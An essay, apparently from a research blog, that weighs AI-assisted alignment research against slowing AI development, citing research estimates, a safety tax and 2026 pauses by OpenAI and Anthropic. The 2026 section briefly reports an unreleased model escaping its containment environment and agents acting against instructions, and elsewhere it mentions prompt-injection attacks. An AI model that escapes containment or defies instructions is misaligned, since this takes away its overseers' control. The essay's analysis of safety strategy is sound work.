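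Even if capabilities research speeds up first, a group ahead of its rivals could stop advancing capabilities and use its AI for alignment. Lukas Finnveden estimated how much research this might produce. He imagines a cautious coalition that starts several months ahead and keeps its lead by advancing as fast as its rivals and leaking nothing. When further progress would create a significant risk of an AI takeover, the coalition stops and works only on alignment until the others catch up.

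He assumed that the coalition had trained its model for a year on a quarter of the computing power of all AI chips that existed in early 2023. The same chips could then run enough copies of the model to produce about 20 million tokens, or pieces of text, per second, with each copy producing 50. He also assumed that 100 tokens do as much for alignment as one second of a human researcher's work, and that ten copies can split the work of producing those 100 tokens.

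Ten copies would therefore work five times as fast as a person. They can also run all day, while people work about eight hours, so each group of ten would do 15 months of a person's work every month. Finnveden concluded that each month of lead would be worth 15,000 researchers working for 15 months. His assumptions seem to give about 40,000 researchers, because 20 million tokens per second is enough for 400,000 copies, or 40,000 groups of ten. But he more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens, so the difference hardly matters.

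For research that people must do in sequence, the 15 months matter more than the number of researchers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States. A lead of six and a half months would give an American coalition about eight years of research, far less than the 25 years each chain takes in Soares's model. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American ones, so a coalition that leaked nothing might get about 17 years. A company acting alone would get much less, because its closest American rival is often only a few months behind.

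Finnveden says the plan could fail if human supervisors were too few or too slow, or if a rival stole the models, which would wipe out the coalition's lead at once. The coalition would also need to be confident that its AI was safe to use, which is harder to achieve than safety itself.

Finnveden thinks the amount of useful work also depends on preparation, so making this plan succeed would call for a lot of alignment research in advance. Research today may be valuable partly because it leaves well-defined problems for a huge number of AI researchers to work on. He also became more interested in methods that work only up to a certain level of ability, such as debate, because people could use them to align the systems that help with the next level. Someone who expected people to do all the research would have less reason to choose such a method, so his shift is some evidence against the direction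 reading.

### A safety tax that changes as AI improves

The extra investment developers must make to keep a technology safe is sometimes called a safety tax. Unlike better solar panels, better AI might help people do research and negotiate treaties, so the size of the investment needed, and people's ability to make it, can change as AI improves.

Suppose safety requires one unit of alignment progress for every four units of capabilities progress. If AI speeds up both equally, a company has to spend a fifth of its research effort on alignment. If AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast but alignment research only twice as fast, the share rises to about 56%. If the speed-ups are reversed, it falls to just under 5%.

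According to one analysis, the tax will probably be highest when AI is mildly or moderately superintelligent. Systems about as clever as people would have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, partly because they would struggle to gain power unnoticed. By the time AI is vastly superhuman, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of how to align it. In between, AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research and still poor at others, so capabilities could get far ahead of safety. The analysis recommends doing more political work now to prepare for a high tax during that period, while continuing safety research on early AGI, since that risk comes first and people can't deal with it later.

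But the tax may not fall as expected. One commenter, who doubted that AI would be good at philosophy, gave only a 30% to 40% chance that a superintelligence trying to do what people wanted would by default avoid causing a catastrophe through bad philosophical judgement. If so, the later period could also be dangerous.

### Would companies use AI for alignment?

A company with human-level AI might use nearly all of it to build better AI. One commenter on this problem argued that it needn't be fatal. If a company devotes 5% of its resources to alignment today and maintains that share, the amount of alignment work will grow as its AI becomes more capable, perhaps enough to keep up with the growing difficulty of alignment.

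In the safety tax example, 5% is enough only if AI speeds up alignment research nearly five times as much as capabilities research. The commenter gave some reasons to expect alignment to benefit more. Alignment research is held back more by a shortage of labour, and much of the theory needs little computing power. Alignment might also have a solution that works at every level of ability, while capabilities researchers can always look for a better algorithm. But Wehner had already accounted for the labour advantage, and still found that poor feedback and other factors outweighed it. Some alignment research also needs a lot of computing power. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, for instance, said that finding every feature in one of their models would take much more computing power than training it.

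Another participant asked why a company would keep spending 5%. It might do only the alignment research that removes an obvious obstacle to better products. That could include preventing attacks that hide instructions in a web page that an AI agent reads, but probably not looking for a flaw that no customer has noticed. Anthropic spent roughly 6% of its research computing power on safety in a sample week, which shows that 5% is realistic but not that it is enough.

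The writer who started the discussion thought 5% might be enough but probably wouldn't be, and preferred to campaign and donate for slower AI development. The commenter who defended the 5% also thought that pausing for even a few years at roughly human-level AI would massively improve the situation, but considered a pause unlikely. They disagreed more about how likely things were to go well without extra time than about whether it would help.

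### Dickens's case for a pause

Michael Dickens makes a similar argument about problems that would remain even if people solved alignment. These include misuse, the welfare of AI systems and animals, s-risks, and people gradually losing influence. He doubts that ordinary research can solve them if transformative AI arrives within a decade. Some resemble philosophical problems on which people have made very little progress in 300 years, and failing to solve even one could be catastrophic.

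He considers letting human-level AI help, but thinks people would still have to stop before AI began improving itself rapidly. He expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at AI research, so superintelligence would probably arrive before the philosophical answers. On balance he favours pausing, although he doubts that people can achieve a pause and isn't sure it would help. Most people don't care much about problems such as wild animal welfare, and an aligned superintelligence might handle them better than we would.

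One reader objected that if people can solve these problems, human-level AI should be able to as well. That seems right, but it doesn't address Dickens's worry about order. The AI also has to solve them before it builds something much more powerful, and someone has to give it the time to do so.

### Buying time in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down, which is a weaker request than an immediate pause.

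In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous agents from the models of the time. They can learn a great deal from current models, so he believed an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument for experimental research, but a weaker one for theory, which depends less on having the latest models.

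The companies have gained much less time than that. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped the environment meant to contain it. Anthropic also paused some training over the summer after its agents acted against instructions, in incidents that Fortune (2026) compared with OpenAI's. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, and it restarted on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI tightened its security and cut off internet access before restarting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

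Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, and no incident had prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wanted laws to slow it down.

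Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei proposes a legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days. Wehner had suggested that a company use each new model only for safety research for its first month.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much these measures would help. The six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*,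 roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

All three work on the AI Futures Project, which favours a much longer slowdown. Lifland stresses how uncertain his figures are, and thinks many years are needed to make the risk very small, even if AI speeds up safety research. The estimates also measure only delay, and moving 100 people from capabilities to safety could improve the balance between the two even if it hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

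By early December, OpenAI had been training again for two months. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. Anthropic's delay was still in effect, but UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and that Amodei might extend the delay in January.

In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic was dropping its pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, partly because competitors might not pause too. The November delay shows that a company can still slow down a little on its own, but not that it would delay for a year.

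### When should a researcher work on slowing AI down?

The case for moving from technical research to work on slowing AI down would be stronger if repeated measurements showed AI speeding up capabilities research much more than alignment research. It would also be stronger if companies cut the share of AI labour they devote to alignment, or if someone found a policy that could realistically delay AI by a year rather than a few days. Evidence that AI could soon do trustworthy alignment theory would weaken the case for a long delay, but make a short one at the right moment more valuable.

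A pause on building better models is more useful once AI has made alignment research faster, but it also stops AI from getting better at that research. If developers pause for a year when AI can only double researchers' speed, researchers get as much done as they would in two years at today's pace, but a tenfold speed-up is delayed. The prospect of automation therefore affects when to slow down, but more time would be useful whether people or AI systems finish the research.

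The direction reading compares alignment projects with one another, so a researcher who leaves to campaign for slower development doesn't show that it is false. Neither does one who designs audits of companies' computing power, which is research but not alignment research. Both choices can count against the spending and blanket readings if the prospect of automation prompted them.

Wehner's forecast matters to the direction reading only when it changes which alignment project is best. For example, a theorist who fears that AI help will come too late for her field has another reason to design tests before working on a proof, because the tests would let AI start on the problem sooner.
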